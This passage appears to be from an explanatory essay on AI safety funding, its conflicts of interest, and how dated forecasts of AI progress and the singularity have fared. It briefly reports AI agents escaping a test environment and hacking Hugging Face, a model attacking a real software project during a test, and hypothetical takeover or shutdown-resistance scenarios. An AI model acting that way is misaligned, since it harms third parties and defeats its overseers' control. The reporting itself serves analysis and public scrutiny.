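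Whether governments or philanthropy appear to be the larger funder can depend on which grants are counted. In counts restricted to individually listed grants, governments appear to have overtaken philanthropy around 2023. By mid-2026, those counts included about $309 million in government funding, with about $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA, and $76 million from Canada, Australia and the US National Science Foundation. But Coefficient Giving's own totals for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million, and many of its grants never appear on a public list.

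Government-led funding also includes money from AI companies. The UK's Alignment Project started with over £15 million in July 2025, and UK AISI later announced its first 60 awards and raised the total to £27 million. OpenAI promised the project $7.5 million, equivalent to about a fifth of that total, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

### From universities to nonprofits

Philanthropists once gave hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research, largely to university labs, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. About three-quarters of the money in Open Philanthropy's seven main AI grants from 2015 to 2021, described earlier, also went to universities (Berkeley, Oxford and Georgetown). The large 2026 grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch went to organizations outside universities.

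No funder publishes the overall split, so these figures are a rough estimate. Those three grants and Tsimerman's total about $308 million. If universities get a fifth of the rest of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, their share of the total is about 14%, and if they get half, it is about 35%. The lower figure is probably closer, because a university lab can rarely absorb such large sums. Resolution's base grant, for example, is 72 times the $1.5 million that Stanford received in 2021 for three years of Percy Liang's alignment research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, a copy of the grant record.

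Resolution's account of its plans shows why donors have moved away from universities. Resolution promises pay well above university and nonprofit levels, a lot of computing power, and large teams that work closely together, which it contrasts with work "at academic speed". Oxford's hiring freeze had already shown Open Philanthropy the risk of funding research through a university.

MATS, which prepares people for careers in AI safety, began as a side project of students connected with Stanford and received its first $250,000 in 2019. It now accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, runs cohorts of around 100, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

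Most of this money is not academic funding in the usual sense. A university researcher needs peer-reviewed papers to get and keep a job, whereas a researcher at a nonprofit depends more on the donor renewing the grant. This matters less when others can check the work. A computer can check Resolution's proofs, although people will still have to judge whether the assumptions describe real AI systems, as with the power-seeking theorems. METR's reviews of AI companies are harder to check because they use confidential evidence.

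### How shares become grants

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company matches its employees' gifts of shares with its own shares. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. In October, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund.

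Anthropic says all this amounts to roughly 20% of its shares. At the offer price, the founders' pledges account for about 7.5%, which leaves about the same for the staff programme. The table also includes the OpenAI Foundation's stake. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) gave a value for it in May.

| Source | Share of company | Approximate value | Can the owners change their minds? |
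|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $75 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 7.5% | $112 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic staff gifts and matching shares | About 7.5% | $113 billion | Not after making the gift |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | $220 billion | No, a nonprofit already owns it |

The Public Benefit Fund is the least certain of these to produce grants. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes it as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. At the board's discretion, the fund could receive another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline that it has not disclosed. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political donations. But in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026),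 law professor Steven Dean says that such a company need not give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back.

The founders' pledges are also voluntary and revocable, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS. Their value depends on the share price, which fell below the offer price within a week and, according to Fortune, was about 45% above it by 4 December. At that price the pledges are worth about $162 billion.

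Employees can often give shares to charity without paying capital gains tax on them. Many will use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that holds the proceeds until the donor recommends a grant. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich objects that these accounts have no deadline for paying out, and that the firms running them earn fees on the money that stays in. Berger replies that they pay out around 20% a year on average, much more than the 5% typical of private foundations. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this wealth has reached any charity yet.

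The likely amount of new funding depends mostly on how fast donors spend. Ransohoff put the combined assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and staff at about $370 billion. Grants would total $37 billion a year at the 10% annual rate Ransohoff considers plausible, $18.5 billion at 5%, and under $6 billion at the 1.5% that Reich says rich people have tended to give. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, a share invented here for illustration, the field would get $3.7 billion, $1.9 billion or $0.6 billion a year. Only the first two clearly exceed what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

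### Who owns the shares

Much of this money is for checking the companies it comes from, which is a problem. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for outside scrutiny just when scrutiny might be most needed. Donors could largely avoid this by selling their shares early and spreading the proceeds across other investments, but selling would not remove the loyalties of donors who still work at an AI company.

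Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, led work on the policy and is married to Anthropic's president. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do such reviews. Groups that want to stop AI development may instead struggle to get funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing it money to serve Anthropic's interests. Her group has a stake in that argument, and a funder might turn it down for many other reasons.

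Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested. They may have sold their shares since, but four of the seven funders in the first table above have or had a direct financial stake in Anthropic's success, and OpenAI's foundation has one in OpenAI's.

We know most about Moskovitz and Tuna, who moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* collects the estimates of the shares' value. Forbes put them at $500 million in November 2025 and later said they were at most 0.8% of the company. At the flotation price, these figures imply a value between about $2 billion and $12 billion. Berger says the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving itself, but nobody has named the nonprofit that holds them.

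This arrangement answers the charge that Moskovitz and Tuna make money from AI scares, but it doesn't fully answer the one about influence, since their philanthropy will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well. The conflict of interest can also arise when a grantee investigates one of Anthropic's rivals. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR to investigate. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, so people with shares in Anthropic were funding an investigation of its main competitor. No one has shown that this affected the findings.

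The commentator Kevin Bass made a stronger accusation in a post with nearly 5 million views. According to Bass, Moskovitz's shares help to fund METR, which then gives Anthropic favourable safety reviews. Protos did not verify this, and there are two reasons to doubt it. METR's list of main supporters, which isn't complete, includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures. METR also sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report in October.

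METR has the strictest funding rules of any recipient described here. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which is valuable to an organisation that tests them. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a pooled fund run by Longview, so some of its money comes from early Anthropic investors. Ajeya Cotra, a member of its technical staff, left Coefficient Giving in 2025.

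Other organisations, including Transformer, mostly rely on disclosure. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists its donors, its conflict of interest policy and $120,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's products. Disclosure lets readers allow for possible bias, but it doesn't give a reviewer another source of income. A reviewer would be safer with an endowment or several donors who hold no shares in AI companies, but few organisations have either.

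### What the money is for

The funders' only evidence for hurrying is that AI is improving fast, so their case, like Karnofsky's in 2016, doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking thinks most of its work is worth doing even if progress is slower.

The funders support work on different risks. In its call for *The Alignment Project*, the UK invites work on making AI do what people intend, and warns that future systems might behave in ways "we cannot fully understand or control". This concern depends on the premises about motives and loss of control, but not on runaway growth. OpenAI's grant to the same project is for work on "safety and security risks from misaligned AI", which could include ordinary failures. The OpenAI Foundation's programme concerns even nearer-term dangers. Fortune (2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI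 co-founder, will run it. Anthropic gives the effect of AI on jobs as an example of what its new fund could address.

Resolution and Tallinn are closest to the older argument. Resolution wants the money because companies may build superintelligence within the next few years. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, off-switches and certification of data centres, which make most sense to someone who fears fast growth and a loss of control. Resolution's full grant and Tallinn's fund together come to about $200 million in 2026, at most a fifth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit.

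Reich suggests that how quickly donors give is another sign of what they believe, since someone who thinks AI will transform the world within 10 or 20 years has a strong reason to give their money away before then. Good Ventures, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available tax filing, and Coefficient Giving expects to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's planned $1 billion is less than 0.5% of its stake in OpenAI, though it would be hard to sell much of a stake that size quickly.

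## 1965 to 2026: how the dated predictions have turned out

Coefficient Giving and Resolution are in a hurry because they expect far more powerful AI within a few years. People have made dated predictions like this since the 1960s, and some of the dates have passed.

A prediction may concern what machines will be able to do, whether their progress will feed on itself and explode, or whether people will suffer a catastrophe as a result. Someone who is right about capability may still be wrong about the explosion or the catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date, an explosion a 40% chance if it does, and a catastrophe a 10% chance if there is an explosion. The chance of all three is 2%. If the AI arrives on time, that chance rises to 4%, so the forecaster has more reason to worry, but the arrival alone is no evidence that the 40% or the 10% was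 right.

### Five predictions

Good's 1965 paper gave a deadline, and Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gave a range of years. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion month by month. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) is about world population, but it uses the kind of growth equation that later models of the singularity rely on.

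| Prediction | What it said would happen | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Could anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population approaches infinity "if it grows as it has grown" | 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years | Wrong: about 8.3 billion people | Yes |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine and an explosion, "more probable than not" | Within the twentieth century | Wrong | Yes |
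| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Not before 2005, otherwise open | Yes, after 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029 and 2045 | Open | The first yes, the second barely |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence and, in one of two endings, the death of nearly everyone | End of 2027, then about 2030 | Open | Yes, step by step |

Good's prediction was off by at least 25 years. He claimed only better than even odds, so one miss is weak evidence against his judgement. It counts more against his reasoning, because he thought that if someone could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, another costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. His guesses about design were much better, although he imagined tiny radio transmitters connecting the neurons. He expected a very large artificial neural network, skilled in language,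 that people would teach partly through positive and negative reinforcement. That describes today's language models fairly well.

Vinge's paper gives two deadlines. The first, in the abstract, is that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, so by 2023. In the text, Vinge writes "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", giving specific dates because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept to the 2005 to 2030 range.

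Unusually, Vinge also described what he would expect if the singularity were not coming. In that case, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work behind it. By 2010 he judged that hardware was still on track. He expected the decisive step to be sudden and perhaps to surprise even the researchers who took it. So far, though, researchers have been able to measure and chart progress toward it.

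Kurzweil's 2029 prediction can be tested. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by then a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. His 2045 prediction is harder to check because it depends on human intelligence expanding about a millionfold, and intelligence has no agreed unit.

Some people now say the singularity is already here. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so in July 2026, and Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Altman added that the change was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and no point on it differs in kind from any other. If "singularity" can mean a stretch of such a curve, almost any date could count as correct.

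### The population that should have become infinite

Von Foerster and colleagues started from the fact that crowding slows the growth of most populations, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle. They suggested that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population might support faster growth. Fitting this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ gave

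$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. In the growth equation used earlier in this account, this is an exponent $r$ of about 2, as in Solomonoff's model of AI. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains before the infinite date.

The formula fit well, with a typical error of about 7% over nearly two thousand years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the evidence of his own day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could predict it to within about 10 years.

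The population's growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites. Yet the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and the population fell clearly behind its predictions only from about 1993, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports. For about thirty years, anyone who watched only the number of people would have thought that the hyperbola still held, although the growth rate had already peaked. The same could happen with AI, so it makes sense to watch the growth rate as well as the level.

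After that the gap widened quickly. The formula gives about 8.3 billion people for 2004, which is the UN estimate of today's population reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*. For the start of 2009 it gives 10.3 billion, the peak that the UN now expects in the mid-2080s. For 1 January 2026 it gives 205 billion.

The paper was right about what a stable population would require. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that the birth rate would have to fall to about half its 1960 level, with slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen to just under half that level, and women now have about 2.2 children on average. The population is still growing because large generations are reaching the age at which people have children. The paper was wrong to expect two thousand years of acceleration to continue for another sixty-six, and no earlier data could have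 tested that expectation.

### Forecasters in bulk

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, from a collection that the Singularity Institute had assembled. They compared each predicted date with the year the prediction was made. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They found little support for a popular joke that people always predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

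Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of other people. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. So the study isn't good evidence that expertise is useless, though the experts did disagree widely.

A forecast of about twenty years is convenient because the event is close enough to be exciting but far enough away that few people will check the forecast later. Good's earliest guess, 1978, was 16 years ahead when he made it, and in 1988 Moravec expected the necessary hardware within 22 years. *AI 2027* made a riskier forecast, because its main events were less than three years away.

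Surveys of AI researchers show a shift towards earlier dates. Thorstad notes that in 2016 the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years, or by about 2056, though the answers depended somewhat on how the question was asked. In a similar survey in 2022, the date for a 50% chance was about 2060. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the date was 2047.

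The predicted year deserves little trust. In the 2023 survey, the same researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, since a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. The shift toward earlier dates is more informative, because it shows that AI researchers were surprised by how fast AI improved and changed their forecasts a lot in one year.

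Expecting human-level AI is also different from expecting an intelligence explosion. In the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the odds were about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

### How AI 2027's authors have graded it

*AI 2027* is the easiest of the five predictions to score because it attaches numbers to particular months, and its authors have done much of the scoring themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If quantitative progress continued at that pace, events that the scenario puts at the end of 2027 would arrive around May 2029.

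One reason for the shortfall was that the AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It explained that METR had not yet published its trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI. The team thought that by late 2025 the speed-up had reached about the level they had assumed for the start of the year. But one of the graders said in an exchange at Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

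Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also revised their forecasts several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their reasons included new data from METR and a shorter estimate of how long time horizons take to double, four months instead of five and a half.

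Kokotajlo also lowered the bar for an automated coder because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. He had assumed that it would need to complete tasks that would take a human three years, with an 80% success rate, and he cut this to one year. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the whole revision.

By August the team was openly unhappy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much faster AI makes engineers, by estimating how long the *extra* speed takes to double. Suppose AI makes engineers twice as fast today, and an automated coder would make them ten times as fast. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 9 times an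 engineer's unaided speed, which takes a little over three doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the wait is about 13 months, and if each takes eight, it is about 25. The new method measures something closer to what matters, but the doubling time is hard to measure, and a four-month error in it still moves the forecast by about a year.

The biggest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI. In August Kokotajlo,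 the most bullish of them, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029.

The February grade put the real world well behind the scenario, and the November grade put it ahead. The grades differ because the first averaged many measures and the second used only the speed-up from AI. The rest of the scenario depends on that speed-up, but it is also among the least certain measures. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were 1.3x instead of 2x. At 1.3x, the world would be behind the scenario, in which AI already makes algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026.

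Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He complains that many of the new forecasts are updates people should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

Another well-known forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted AI of general human ability by 2027. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* graded eight of the essay's major predictions. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade away. That prediction was about competition rather than capability, and its failure affects the essay's geopolitical argument most.

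### The case that nothing had happened

While the *AI 2027* team was assessing how far the world had fallen behind its scenario, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis rejected the timeline altogether in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He compared the scenario, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the evidence from 2023 to 2025. He concluded that none of the things they require had occurred: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. His paper is dated 30 November 2025, so a year of later evidence can now be used to check his conclusion.

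His first claim was that people had conceived every major architectural advance, and that no leading model had proposed, tested or deployed a new kind of architecture that its makers had not supplied. Humans choose the goals and the search space, so in his view the models only optimise within them.

In 2026 AI produced much that its makers had not supplied. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

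Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the long-standing assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, followed in November.

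These results are strong evidence that such models can have important new ideas. They don't quite refute El Louadi's literal claim, which is about designs for AI. A computer can check a proof quickly, but testing a new AI architecture takes an expensive training run. METR found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, which suggests that a narrow version of his claim still holds.

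He also wrote that every experiment in self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles. His evidence is that the gains of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models flatten after two to four additional reasoning steps. But those gains come from a model thinking longer about one problem, not from a model helping to build a better successor. He also cites a review, "McKenzie et al. (2025)", that is missing from his list of references.

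His second claim is that progress has been smooth, with no sign of self-acceleration, and he supports it with a graph of model error that falls along a straight line. He calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using a known rule for how error falls as computing power rises, rather than from test results. The line would be straight whether or not AI had begun to speed up research, because it leaves out everything except computing power. METR's index of Anthropic's models, which does use test scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, the month before his paper, as it did before.

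### Shrinking gains on a capped test

El Louadi's third claim is about diminishing returns. He reports that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to $250 billion, while the yearly gain on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the maximum score is 100%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so a gain of 16.1 points was impossible from then on.

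The cap distorts the gains well before a model reaches it. A standard model in the theory of testing gives the percentage of right answers as

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability relative to the difficulty of the questions. (This version ignores lucky guesses.) Each extra unit of $\theta$ multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. The table shows two imaginary series of models. The ability of the first rises by one unit every year. The ability of the second rises by 1, then 1.5, then 2, then 2.5, so its progress is accelerating.

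| Year | Steady progress: score | Gain | Accelerating progress: score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | | 50.0 | |
| 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 73.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 92.4 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 98.9 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 99.9 | 1.0 |

The gains shrink in both series, and by the end they are smaller in the accelerating one. Yearly gains on MMLU should therefore shrink near the top of the scale, whatever is happening to ability. Errors in the test lower the ceiling further. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain an error.

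El Louadi may still be right that each improvement costs more than the last, since spending has soared. But in the economists' growth model described earlier, rising costs alone don't rule out acceleration. Time horizons have no upper limit of this kind. They have doubled faster since 2023 than before, though companies have also spent far more.

### What is left of the objection

El Louadi's table of risks lists "None observed" for the misalignment of a superintelligence, which must be true while no superintelligence exists. He also wrote that catastrophic failures in present systems had become rarer by orders of magnitude every year, and that models were, if anything, too deferential to people. In 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Some of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed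 in October happened during internal use, not evaluations. "Too deferential" describes these cases poorly, though none was lethal and nothing in the reports suggests that the models were seeking lasting power.

He also described AI investment as a bubble with lagging revenues. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune, although the company still had an operating loss of $567 million. Investors could be overpaying even if AI can improve itself, just as many people lost money on railways that worked.

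His most general argument is that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical. How much more depends on what the hypothesis predicted for those years. Good's version predicted an explosion before 2001, and the absence of one counts heavily against it. But someone who expects an explosion only after AI can do most AI research would have expected none between 1965 and 2024, because AI was doing almost none of that research. Someone who expects no explosion at all would have expected the same, so those years provide almost no evidence for or against this version. The next few years will provide much better evidence.

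Several of El Louadi's claims have held up. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an AI that keeps improving itself without human help, and by Anthropic's own measure Claude had not reached full autonomy on any of the company's AI research by August 2026. No AI has caused a catastrophe. A few companies control a very large share of the computing power, which would matter even if AI stopped improving. He also concedes that data through 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration.

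### Scoring an explosion or a catastrophe

The results in mathematics support predictions of rapid gains in capability. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, so a system that proves famous theorems but still needs people to choose its research doesn't qualify. The theorems are weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion. Mathematical talent helps AI research only to the extent that a shortage of ideas limits it, and experiments also need chips.

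Anthropic's doubled pace doesn't show whether a software intelligence explosion has begun, because the company's chips and staff were changing too. Forecasters could make their claims easier to score by saying how many doublings they expect before progress slows, since the initial acceleration would be the same for five doublings as for fifteen.

Catastrophe is the hardest of the three to score. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds a superhuman AI, a claim that can't be proven wrong until someone builds one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has come closer to naming a date. As Mowshowitz summarises his view, AI could take over within 6 to 12 months of November 2026, and companies should pause until safety has improved. If no takeover has happened by November 2027, that won't refute a claim about what could happen. If companies do pause, the absence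 of a takeover would be even harder to interpret, because the warning might have prevented one.

Nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast of extinction. Everyone who checks such a forecast will find that it hasn't come true yet, so a long record of failures is less reassuring than it would be for predictions about the economy. Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by predicting events that would come before a catastrophe and leave witnesses. For example, they could give a probability that by the end of 2027 an AI system will keep running on stolen computers for a month while its developer tries to shut it down.
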